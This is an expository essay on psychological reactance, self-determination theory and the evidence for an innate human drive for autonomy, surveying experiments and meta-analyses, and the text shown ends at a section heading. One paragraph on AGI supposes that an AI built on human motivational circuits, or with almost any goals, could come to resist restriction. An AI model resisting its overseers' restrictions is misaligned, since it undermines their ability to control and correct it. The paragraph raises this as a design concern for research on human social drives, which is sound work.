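# Psychological reactance, the need for autonomy and the case for an innate human autonomy drive

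## What an innate drive for autonomy would mean, and how to test for one

People often resist when someone restricts their choices. They argue, disobey, or want the forbidden thing more. Psychologists call this psychological reactance and have studied it since the 1960s. They have also found that people like to choose even when choosing gains them nothing, and that people tend to report better lives when they feel their actions are their own. Researchers disagree about whether these responses come from an innate drive for autonomy or from what each person learns about the uses of choice.

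A toddler who has recently learned to eat with a spoon may protest if her father, in a hurry, takes it and starts feeding her. She may clamp her mouth shut, grab for the spoon and scream, although the food is the same and arrives faster. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010), a review of research on choice and control, cites evidence that once children have mastered a skill such as feeding themselves, they resist adults who try to take it over.

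The scream could have at least four explanations. It may be reactance, a motivational state that arises when someone threatens or removes a freedom a person believes she has, and that pushes her to get it back. In that case the child had no such motivation before her father took the spoon, and it ends when she gets the spoon back. Or the scream may be a sign of an unmet need, something she requires to do well, as she requires sleep. A child whom adults feed, dress and steer all day would then fare worse over the months, whether or not she ever protested. She may also like choosing for herself all the time, not only when provoked. On a calm day she would then pick the meal with the spoon over the meal without it, even if it meant eating a bite or two less.

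The simplest explanation is that she has learned, not necessarily consciously, that having the spoon lets her eat the peaches and leave the peas. If so, she would stop screaming if her father reliably served peaches. This explanation requires only an appetite and the ability to learn, not a drive for autonomy.

### The terms

Choice means having more than one option and selecting among them oneself. Control is the degree to which one's actions change what happens, and perceived control is the belief that they do. A person can have choice but little control, as Botti, Iyengar and McGill show in *Choice freedom* (2022) with the game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant picks one of three closed doors and wins whatever is behind it, which could be a car or a goat. She chooses freely but has little control, because she cannot tell which door leads to which prize. If the doors were opened before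 she chose, she would have both choice and control.

Writers use "autonomy" to mean several things. Botti and colleagues mean the feeling of being the origin of one's actions, whatever their outcome. In self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's theory of motivation, autonomy means acting with a sense of willingness and endorsement. A person can have that sense while following a rule or depending on someone else. The toddler who gladly opens her mouth for her father is autonomous in this sense, even though he is holding the spoon.

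In the same theory, a need is an experience that everyone requires for well-being, whether or not they desire it. A drive makes a creature want something, or makes the lack of it unpleasant. Needs and drives usually, but not always, go together. The body needs oxygen, yet someone who breathes pure nitrogen can pass out with little warning, because the urge to gasp responds mainly to carbon dioxide. So evidence that people do better with autonomy doesn't show that they have a drive to seek it. Sheldon and Gunz, in *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009), pointed out that self-determination researchers had not examined whether unmet needs move people to act. Their own three studies provided evidence that people who feel short of autonomy come to want more of it. This is some evidence of a drive, but it doesn't show where the desire comes from.

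Self-determination theorists have little doubt that the need for autonomy is innate. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe human capacities for autonomy as "rooted in our biology and adaptive histories", and *Basic Psychological Needs*, a page on the theory's website, lists "inherent" and "universal" among the criteria that an experience must meet to count as a basic need. Anyone who calls autonomy a basic need in this technical sense is therefore already claiming that it is innate.

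A reward function is the part of a learning system, in a brain or a program, that scores events as good or bad and so trains what the system wants. The human reward function scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), equates this function with people's innate drives. An innate drive for autonomy would then mean that the function scores having a choice as good, or losing one as bad, before the person has learned what choices are for. A learned desire for autonomy would be more like the desire for money, which no one is born with but people come to feel strongly.

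That leaves "innate" itself. A trait is innate if it develops reliably without anyone teaching it or rewarding it into existence; experience can still shape it afterwards. The word has a bad record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in scientific use, among them "present at birth", "shared by all members of a species" and "not learned". He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions and kept eight as workable. (Heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is a separate matter again.)

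Researchers go wrong when they establish one of these properties and assume the rest. They may find a trait at birth and conclude that experience cannot change it. But Bateson's own work on imprinting, the process by which young birds become attached to a parent, showed that traits which appear early can be highly sensitive to the surroundings. Scientific training seems to do little to prevent this mistake. When Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave scientists and laypeople a questionnaire about birdsong, the scientists were just as ready as the laypeople to call a song innate on the basis of a single feature: that it was fixed, typical of the species, or useful to the bird.

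### Born to choose, or taught to

Leotti and colleagues make the strongest claim for innateness. They conclude that "we are born to choose" and argue that choosing satisfies a need for control much as eating satisfies hunger. They cite evidence that animals and people offered two options of equal expected value prefer the one that leads to a further choice, even though choosing again takes effort. Restriction is also stressful, even without injury. Rodents that experimenters hold still show raised heart rates, release stress hormones and develop stomach ulcers. Four-month-old infants react badly when a reward they had been producing by their own movements starts to arrive regardless of what they do. A network linking the prefrontal cortex with the striatum, a region deep in the brain that processes reward, seems to underlie the perception of control. Creatures that believe they can affect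 their surroundings also cope better with stress, which would help explain why control evolved to be pleasant.

Leotti and colleagues accept that the preference can change. Personal experience of control, and learning what a society rewards, can alter how much control people perceive and how much they want to exert, and Leotti and colleagues suggest that this may explain cultural differences. People may also want to have choices without wanting to make them. In a health-care study that Leotti and colleagues cite, 95.6 per cent of 823 participants called having choices extremely important, but only 30.3 per cent said the same of making them.

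The argument is also less precise than the slogan. Much of the evidence concerns control, and Leotti and colleagues treat control, self-efficacy and self-determination as names for largely the same phenomenon. Iyengar, with Botti and McGill, later distinguished them more carefully. A rodent in a restraint tube has lost the ability to move, which is much more than losing a choice between options. Leotti and colleagues also hold that a patient who leaves a decision to a doctor is still exercising control, by choosing not to choose. If deciding and declining to decide both count as signs of the need, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against it. They also leave for future research whether choosing is rewarding apart from its consequences, which is close to the central question.

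On the opposing view, people learn to value choice, and they can do so without being taught. A child gets what she wants at the moment more often when she picks for herself than when others pick for her, so choice itself eventually becomes attractive, as money does. In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (1980), Catania and Sagvolden found that pigeons consistently preferred free choice, and they offered two explanations that both fitted their results: the pigeons might have learned that free choice more often makes the momentarily preferred option available, or evolution might have favoured pigeons that like to choose.

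Research on people gives the learning view some support. In the studies that *Choice versus no choice* (2024) reviews, 103 of 131 participants preferred to have a choice, 8 preferred not to, and 20 had no preference. Several of the studies showed that past rewards for choosing or not choosing affected the preference, and in most of the studies the preference did not last. A preference that changes with rewards looks learned, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because experience also changes what people like to eat, and hunger is not a learned drive.

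Societies then add their own lessons. Children in some countries grow up with storybooks and constitutions that celebrate personal freedom. Botti and colleagues report that people in the United States are more likely than people in India to see a given behaviour as a choice, rather than just something a person did.

Those who think the drive for autonomy is innate and those who think it is learned can both accept that adults like to choose. They disagree about whether a person would still like to choose if they had never benefited from choosing or heard anyone praise it. Nobody can raise such a person, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

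### Six tests and their limits

The closest substitute is to study children early, before adults have had much chance to teach them. The unhappy four-month-olds were too young to have absorbed a political culture of freedom, but they had already had four months in which crying and kicking brought results. They also learned the connection between action and result during the experiment itself, before the experimenters broke it. Ethologists, biologists who study animal behaviour, once hoped to get clearer evidence by raising songbirds that never heard their own species and seeing what they sang. Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that a normal song under these conditions shows only that the bird can develop it without the experience the experimenters withheld. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the field, came to agree. Early appearance in children has the same limit, because it rules out only particular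 lessons. Late appearance proves little either way, since many innate traits don't appear until puberty.

Evidence from other species rules out the influence of language and ideology, but not of learning, which pigeons do well. Experimenters can also easily mistake artefacts for a desire for freedom. In *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference for spatial location* (2026), only three of eleven pigeons significantly preferred having a choice, while seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred having no choice. Two of the three that preferred choice strongly favoured one location among the final options, so they may have wanted only access to that location.

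If people in every culture resist restriction, local values cannot be the whole cause. But a universal response can still be learned if people everywhere have the same experience, as when they learn that fire burns. Differences between cultures don't disprove an innate drive either, because the innate view allows culture to modify the preference. A society whose members did not mind restriction in any part of life would damage that view.

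Brain evidence is probably the easiest kind to over-read. Learned values have brain mechanisms too, so activity in a reward region when someone chooses shows that the brain treats choice as valuable, but not how it came to do so. The location of the activity might help distinguish an innate drive from a learned preference. Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the logic of the innate drives. If that division is right, the network that Leotti and colleagues point to lies in the learning part, where a learned preference would also show up. A circuit in the steering part that responded to restriction itself would be much stronger evidence of an innate drive.

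Having an evolutionary function is the easiest test for a proposed innate drive to pass. William James listed about forty human instincts in 1890, including an impulse in everyone to conceal love affairs, and later authors' lists ran from two instincts to 110. The usefulness of choice is also consistent with either an innate or a learned preference for it. If choosing helped our ancestors get food and avoid danger, natural selection could have built in a taste for it, but each individual could also discover the benefit for herself. The function is evidence for innateness mainly where learning would come too late or involve too much effort or risk.

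The last test is whether people keep choosing when it brings no gain. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, had people decide repeatedly between picking one of two images themselves and taking the image that a computer assigned. The best odds of a reward were the same either way. Participants opted to choose in 64 per cent of trials on average, and they kept doing so when one of their two images always brought a reward and the other never did, so that choosing could only add mistakes. This counts against the idea that they chose for immediate gain, although their pay did not depend directly on the rewards they collected, so mistakes cost them little. The result also does not show whether the preference is innate or a habit, because a habit can persist after it stops bringing any gain.

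A preference for choosing could pass all six tests without being innate, if every individual learned it early in life because choosing is rewarded nearly everywhere. Such a preference would appear in infants, in pigeons and in every culture. It would have a brain mechanism and a use, and it could persist after the rewards stopped. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the preference before choosing had ever been rewarded, or in animals for which it never had been.

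The answer also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. If the human reward function contains a drive for autonomy, engineers who copied human motivational circuits into an AGI might copy resistance to restriction along with compassion, unless they found the circuit for autonomy and left it out. If people instead learn to value choice because it is useful, leaving out a circuit would not be enough, because an AGI with almost any goals could learn the same thing. Byrnes, who studies human social drives as a starting point for AGI, warns against "slavishly copying" them, in part because the same drives may produce different behaviour in a machine that has not grown up in a human body and culture.

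## Reactance theory and the experiments that threaten people's freedom

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory of reactance in 1966. He was trying to explain why children sometimes do the opposite of what adults tell them, why people can resent a favour, and why propaganda so often fails.

### Brehm's theory

The handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides reactance theory into four steps. A person has a freedom, something threatens or removes it, she feels reactance, and she tries to restore the freedom.

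Brehm used "a freedom" more narrowly than political philosophers do, to mean a particular thing a person believes she can do or a particular opinion she believes she can hold. She has to know about it and feel capable of it. If a town closes the deep end of its swimming pool, it takes a freedom from swimmers but not from people who can't swim.

A ban eliminates a freedom, while advice or social pressure only threatens it. Even a favour can arouse reactance if the recipient feels obliged to return it, and so can an obstacle that arises by chance.

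Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom was more important and the threat was greater. He also expected it to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, so losing one of three television channels should be worse than losing one of thirty. Researchers have rarely tested this last prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in support, from 1970, and one against, from 1975. A threat to one freedom can also imply threats to others. If a new manager tells an employee which chair to sit in, the employee may wonder what else the manager intends to decide.

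The most direct way to restore a freedom is to use it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect. People who can't do the forbidden thing themselves may encourage others to do it, or become hostile to whoever forbade it. They may also find the lost option more attractive and the imposed one less so. Because the theory allows so many reactions, almost any sign of displeasure can count as support for it unless researchers predict a specific reaction in advance.

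### Records, essays and detergent

In the best-known early experiment, Brehm and three colleagues offered people a free record. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) report in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that participants who learned they could not have a particular record, and had to choose another, rated the lost record as much more desirable. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, was not convinced by experiments of this kind because he thought the students had too little at stake and might have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Scarcity may also explain the higher ratings, since people often value scarce things more.

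In *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) set up an experiment in which participants lost only the freedom to choose which side of an issue to argue. Ninety-nine women at Duke University, nearly all of them in pairs, marked their opinions on 15 issues on 31-point scales. The experimenters then told each woman that she would write short essays on five of the issues, and that her partner would decide which side she argued in at least the first, though her partner might ask for her preference. Each participant then received a note, supposedly from her partner, about whether the government should stop giving aid to church-run schools. The experimenters had written all the notes and always assigned the participant the side she already favoured.

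In one group, the partner's note politely stated a preference and asked if that was all right. In the other two groups, the partner announced what both of them would argue. Some of these women expected their partner to choose the position for only this essay, and the rest expected her to choose it for all five.

The women then marked their opinion again. Those with the polite note had moved 1.4 points further towards the side they were about to argue. Those with the blunt note had moved 0.3 points away from it if they expected one such decision, and 4.2 points away if they expected five. The share of women who moved away was 30, 43 and 63 per cent respectively. The last two groups had received the same note, so people seem to have been upset mostly by the decisions still to come.

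The effect of the blunt note alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Sensenig and Brehm had also failed to find an effect of implied threats in an earlier experiment, in which people chose between pictures, although they did tend to avoid the picture they were told to choose. Sensenig and Brehm blamed that result on a weak design. They also considered whether the women were annoyed with a rude partner, but the three groups rated their partners as about equally likeable and competent.

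Mazis wanted to study a freedom that mattered to people outside a laboratory, so he studied a ban on phosphate detergents in Florida. On 1 January 1972 Dade County, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession or use of these detergents because phosphates pollute water. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami, and 45 in Tampa, where there was no ban, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most. The Miami women gave higher average ratings on all seven qualities, which included whiteness and gentleness. Their overall average was 8.6 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 8.0 in Tampa. They were also less inclined to agree that government should play an important role in protecting water from pollution. Some households hoarded phosphate detergent before the ban or smuggled it in from neighbouring counties.

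But by then Miami's women had spent weeks washing with the new detergents. If these cleaned less well, the old ones would have looked better even without reactance. Mazis recognised this and put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of all its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying the brand they knew. Another 44 had to switch brands. The switchers rated phosphate-free detergents lower, at 7.0 against 7.9, and 71 per cent of them thought these detergents cost more to use, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

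But the two groups gave the banned detergents the same ratings, even though the switchers disliked the ones they now had to use. Mazis had predicted that switchers would dislike their new detergents "and/or" value the banned ones more, so either result would have fit his prediction. He suggested that people already rated their old detergents too highly for the scores to rise much, which fits poorly with his finding that scores were higher in Miami than in Tampa. The switchers may also have disliked their new detergents because shoppers are often suspicious of unfamiliar brands.

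*Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages* (Reich and Robertson, 1979) reports three field experiments that measured behaviour rather than opinions such as detergent ratings. The participants were 390 children at public swimming pools. Messages that explicitly ordered the children not to litter led to more littering than messages that appealed to social norms. The comparison leaves open whether the orders increased littering or the appeals to norms reduced it.

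### Measuring reactance as anger and negative thoughts

None of these studies measured reactance itself. Brehm considered it a hypothetical state that nobody could observe directly, and researchers inferred it from what people did or preferred. In 2005, the communication researchers Dillard and Shen devised a way to measure it, described in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015).

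Dillard and Shen had people read a persuasive message. To measure perceived threat, they used four items asking whether the message threatened the readers' freedom to choose, tried to decide for them, tried to manipulate them or tried to pressure them. The readers also rated how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down whatever had come to mind. Independent raters then classified these thoughts as supportive, neutral or negative.

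Dillard and Shen used the results to compare four models of reactance. It might consist only of negative thoughts, only of anger, of both with separate effects on how people respond to the message, or of both mixed so closely that they act as a single state. The last, called the intertwined model, fitted best in both of their studies, and Rains later analyzed 20 studies and reached the same conclusion. Most research on messages now measures reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts.

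But anger and counterarguments also have causes other than lost freedom. People get angry when someone insults them, and they argue with claims they think are false. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) points out that the motivational part of reactance, the push to restore a freedom, remains largely a theoretical assumption.

The messages in the experiments make this problem worse. Researchers usually compare forceful wording, such as "must" and "should", with mild wording, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". But in an anti-drug study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, one of the forceful messages was "Only complete idiots would do drugs". A teenager's irritation at this may have more to do with the word "idiots" than with any threat to her freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments with environmental appeals in which features of the pictures,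 such as contrasting images and the emotion on a face, also changed how threatened people felt, although a picture of an angry face doesn't take away any options.

Experiments that restore some of people's freedom give better evidence that freedom matters. In *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), an online experiment with 814 people, offering a choice of behaviours reduced reactance, most clearly when the message was forceful. If readers were only offended by the tone, it is not obvious why a second option should calm them. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that people comply more often when a request ends with a reminder that they are free to refuse. Such reminders don't always work, and they can be counterproductive after a mild message.

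Threats to freedom can also raise people's heart rates. In experiments that Steindl and colleagues describe, participants imagined that someone prevented them from visiting a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rates rose at once if the restriction seemed illegitimate, but only after a delay if they received reasons for it. This response therefore seems to depend partly on whether people think the restriction is fair.

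### How large the effects are

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. According to the summary in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), forceful wording made people feel that their freedom was under threat, and this feeling was strongly associated with anger and negative thoughts. These reactions were in turn consistently but rather weakly associated with less persuasion. The results varied widely between studies, and adding more forceful features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

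Li and Shi's *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) covers 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. They expressed each relationship as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Link | Correlation | Effect sizes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
| Forceful wording and reactance (both measures) | 0.20 | 53 |
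| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

These effects are fairly small. With a correlation of 0.20, someone who reads a forceful message will show more reactance than someone who reads a mild version of it about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The resulting loss of persuasion is smaller still, because forceful wording has to cause anger and the anger then has to reduce persuasion. Multiplying the coefficients for these two links, 0.21 and −0.23, gives about −0.05. This means that a reader of the forceful message would be less persuaded than a reader of the other message about 53 times in 100. This rough calculation leaves out other effects of forceful wording, which can also make a message clearer. The link between anger and persuasion may also partly run the other way, since people who already disagree with a message are more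 likely to be annoyed by it. Randomly assigning the messages doesn't rule this out, because the experimenters don't control who gets angry.

Single experiments can mislead about what arouses reactance. The 2015 experiment with 814 people also found that messages about what readers stood to lose aroused more reactance than messages about what they stood to gain. But Li and Shi pooled 12 effect sizes on this question and found no significant difference.

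Boomerang effects, in which people move away from what a message recommends, are harder to find than simple resistance. Sensenig and Brehm expected this because they thought a good argument or an expert speaker would usually pull people towards a message while reactance pulled them away, so reactance would more often weaken persuasion than reverse it. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) similarly concluded that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change may arouse reactance in conservatives, but that there is no meta-analytic evidence that these messages backfire.

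### When people accept restrictions

Laurin and colleagues noticed that two bodies of research led to opposite predictions about how people respond to new restrictions. According to reactance theory, people should resent a restriction and value the lost freedom more. According to research on rationalization, they should persuade themselves that the restriction is a good thing. Laurin and colleagues suspected that the response depends on how final the restriction is.

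In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law still needed a majority vote, which it would probably get. Compared with the first group, people who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and people who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably. Across all participants, the second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects were clear among frequent drivers and absent among people who rarely drove.

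Another possible explanation is that a law that is sure to pass looks like a better law, since nobody seems to be opposing it. To test this, Laurin and colleagues told 258 US residents about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If people were judging only the quality of the law, a ban that was certain to pass in India should also have affected their attitudes, but it did not. Using a phone while driving became less important to them when the American ban was certain to pass, and more important when it was only likely to pass.

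The second experiment had eight groups of only about 32 people each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Laurin and colleagues also doubted that people would rationalize everything. They thought that if the American government announced it would arrange all marriages, people might not come to like the idea even if it was certain to happen.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains the pattern in practical terms. Fighting a restriction is pointless if people can't change it, but if they might beat it, wanting the restricted thing more will help motivate them to fight. Schumpe and Leander connect this to Brehm's later theory that people put the most energy into goals that are difficult but still possible. Reactance should then be weak when a freedom is either very easy or impossible to restore.

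On this view, the early experiments worked because the losses were not final. Laurin and colleagues point out that a student who could not get the record from the experimenter could still buy it in a shop. Miami banned phosphate detergent completely, but neighbouring counties still sold it, and smugglers brought it in from there.

People also seem to need to notice a restriction before they resent it, so reactance is evidently less automatic than a reflex. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy. Feeling insecure may also reduce reactance. In research that Rosenberg and colleagues summarise, people who felt safe and certain showed the most reactance to a controlling message, while people who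 felt uncertain responded similarly to controlling and supportive messages.

In 1975 Wortman and Brehm proposed that people who expect to control an outcome at first respond to losing control with anger and greater effort. If their efforts keep failing, they stop expecting control and become passive, a state psychologists call learned helplessness.

Mikulincer (1988) tested this in *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems* by giving undergraduates zero, one or four unsolvable problems and then another task. He compared students who tended to blame themselves for bad events with those who tended to blame circumstances. After one unsolvable problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others, and they did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and their performance fell. Wortman and Brehm had predicted this switch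 from effort to defeat, at least for people who thought success was up to them. Other experiments have produced less clear results, and the sociologist Peggy Thoits says the evidence is inconsistent on whether uncontrollable stress makes people try harder or give up.

It is also hard to predict how people will respond to a second threat. Rosenberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people vented their reactance on an irritating first message, which served as a decoy, and were then easier to persuade. Two of these researchers, Siegel and Rosenberg, have also proposed a "reactive spiral", in which a first threat makes people more sensitive to the next one if their reactance has not yet died down. A theory that allows for both effects needs a way to tell beforehand whether the initial reactance has died down.

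### Learning to expect a freedom

According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, reactance theory assumes that people have an innate desire for autonomy. But Brehm's first condition for reactance is that people must believe they have a freedom before they can feel its loss, so learning is involved from the start. Sensenig and Brehm stated that a restriction alone is not enough to arouse reactance. Before threatening participants' freedom, they had to give participants the impression of having some influence over the choice of side.

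People learn which freedoms they have from experience, from the law and from what others tolerate. The toddler in the earlier example can feel reactance over the spoon only because she has discovered that she can feed herself. Six months before, her father could have held it without threatening any freedom she knew of. The freedoms that matter to people also vary with culture.

Even if people learn what their freedoms are, they could still be born with a tendency to defend them. Similarly, children have to learn which toys are theirs, but they may not have to learn to be upset when someone takes one away.

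People might also be born with something more general. They get frustrated when they fail to get almost any good thing they expected, and reactance could be an instance of this. Schumpe and Leander offer another general mechanism for the appeal of forbidden things. In their account, an action that harms one goal seems especially effective for another, much as ice cream seems more enjoyable to a dieter because it is bad for the diet. They still treat autonomy as a need that reactance can serve, but the mechanism would work for other goals too.

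The experiment with the records can't rule out ordinary frustration, because the participants lost a record as well as a choice. The essay experiment is better at ruling this out, because every woman was going to argue the side she already favoured and lost only her say in the decision. But another person gave the orders, and people may resent taking orders from an equal because it lowers their status, regardless of any loss of freedom. A cleaner test would remove a choice without making the outcome worse or having anyone give an order.

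Even that test would not show whether the reaction was innate if the participants were adults, because adults have had many more years than two-year-olds to learn why choices are useful.

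## Self-determination theory, its reward experiments and its surveys of well-being

Reactance theory describes what people do when someone threatens a particular freedom, while self-determination theory also applies when there is no threat. Deci and Ryan hold that people need to feel that their actions are their own, and that they do worse without this feeling even if they never protest.

Self-determination theory grew out of an argument about rewards. In the 1960s most psychologists explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that followed it. Drive theorists added that a reward works because it relieves a bodily lack, such as hunger or thirst. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) recounts that neither group could easily explain play and exploration. Animals explore without obvious reward, and in some experiments they put up with pain or gave up food to do it.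 In 1959 the psychologist Robert White proposed an innate need to have an effect on one's surroundings. Richard de Charms suggested in 1968 that people also need to feel like the origin of their actions rather than a pawn.

### Three needs

Deci and Ryan list three needs. Competence is the feeling of being effective and able to use one's skills. Relatedness is the feeling of caring about others who care in return. Autonomy is the sense of willingness and endorsement described earlier.

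An experience must meet nine criteria to be added to the theory's list of needs, and five of these are basic. It must be psychological, unlike sleep. People must do well with it and badly without it. It must have evolved as part of human nature, be distinct from the other needs, and matter to everyone, although psychologists who compare cultures dispute whether autonomy does. The other four criteria follow from these. A need should affect many parts of life and show up in concrete experiences. It should help explain why some homes and workplaces are better for people than others. It should also lead people, at least some of the time, to seek out what satisfies it.

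Only this last criterion resembles a drive. In drive theory, a drive comes from a deficit and fades once the deficit is gone, so a rat that has eaten enough stops working for food. Self-determination theorists instead compare psychological needs to nutrients, which people can lack without craving them. They also expect people to seek autonomy even when they already have plenty, because they think satisfying a need supports growth as well as making up a deficit.

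### From pressure to willingness

The theory places people's reasons for acting on a scale from controlled to autonomous. Suppose a city requires cyclists to wear helmets. One cyclist wears hers because the police fine people who don't. Another would feel guilty without one. A third cares about protecting his head, and a fourth sees the helmet as part of the careful way he tries to live. The theorists call the first two reasons controlled and the other two autonomous. At the most autonomous end of the scale is intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, as many people do when they ride a bicycle.

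All four cyclists obey the same law, and two do so autonomously. In *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, Bradshaw and Ryan (2026) therefore distinguish autonomy from freedom, independence, free will and individualism, which people often confuse with it. For example, someone may act independently only because nobody will help.

A need for autonomy, in the sense of a need to act willingly, doesn't imply that people will resist every restriction, because they may come to agree with some of them. Evidence that everyone has this need wouldn't by itself show that anyone has an innate dislike of losing options.

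### Deci's puzzle experiments

Deci wanted to know what happens to people's interest in an activity when they are paid for it and the payment then stops. In the first experiment in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, 1971), 24 people assembled three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on different days. In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room, supposedly to choose more puzzles. The participants could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever else they liked. Deci secretly recorded how long they spent on the puzzles during this break and used that time to measure their intrinsic motivation.

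In the second session, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved, while the other group earned nothing. Before the third, Deci told the paid group that the money had run out. They then spent much less time on the puzzles than they had in the first session, whereas behaviourists would have expected their interest to return to its original level. The unpaid group showed no comparable drop. With so few people, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

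Deci then studied two four-person teams of headline writers at a college newspaper and paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had been paid barely improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, but enjoying the work could also make a writer spend longer on it. In a third experiment, much like the first, he used praise instead of money and found no loss of interest. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the groups differed before the rewards began.

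### The dispute over rewards

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments of this kind. Most measured what people did once the rewards had stopped, how interesting they said the task was, or both. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments.

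The table shows the difference between rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that the rewarded group showed less interest. The 1999 figures include outliers.

| Reward | Behaviour, 1999 | Reported interest, 1999 | Behaviour, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Unexpected reward | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Expected reward not tied to the task | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
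| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

A difference of −0.40 means that a rewarded person would show less interest than an unrewarded one about 61 times in 100. The behavioural results are close to what Deci and Ryan's theory predicts. Rewards reduced interest when people had to do something to get them, but surprise rewards had no effect.

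Reported interest fits the theory less well. Deci and colleagues found that rewards for finishing a task had a statistically significant effect on reported interest (−0.17) only after they removed two outliers. With all 15 studies, the effect was −0.03. People may stop doing something because they now expect payment for it, even if they enjoy it as much as before.

Some of the loss of interest may also be unrelated to autonomy. Rewards did the most harm when they paid people less than the maximum, with an effect of −0.88 after one outlier was removed. People who get such a reward learn that they did badly, which threatens their sense of competence. Ten studies offer a better test, because both groups learned that they had done well and only one group was rewarded for it. The effect in these studies was −0.20.

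Learning could explain the effect too. Parents promise pudding to children who eat their peas, but seldom the reverse, so a child could conclude that when someone offers a reward for doing something, it is probably unpleasant. Rewards for working on a task reduced interest about twice as much in children as in college students, which makes it unlikely that the effect comes from years of paid work, but even preschoolers know that adults offer rewards for unpleasant tasks. Psychologists in the 1950s also reported that rewards could disrupt spontaneous activities in other primates, which had presumably learned less about what rewards imply.

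Judy Cameron and David Pierce, of the University of Alberta, disputed that rewards do much harm. Their 1994 meta-analysis covered about 100 studies, and in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) they argued that rewards reduced interest only in narrow circumstances that teachers could easily avoid. Deci and colleagues called the meta-analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001). They objected that it included tasks chosen to be boring, in which people had little interest to lose, and studies without proper control groups.

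Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce then published another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* (2001). They found that rewards were generally harmless and could increase interest in dull tasks. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied that Cameron's new analysis appeared to repeat the errors of her earlier ones.

The two sides' results are closer than their language suggests. For material rewards as a whole, Cameron and Pierce found an effect on behaviour of −0.21 and Deci and colleagues found −0.34, both statistically significant. The larger disagreement is about how far the result applies. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013), nearly all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, mostly with children. In workplace studies, Lehtivuori found no significant correlation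 between performance pay and employees' interest in their work (0.05), and a weak negative one (−0.10) when employees saw the pay more as control than as feedback.

### Giving people choices

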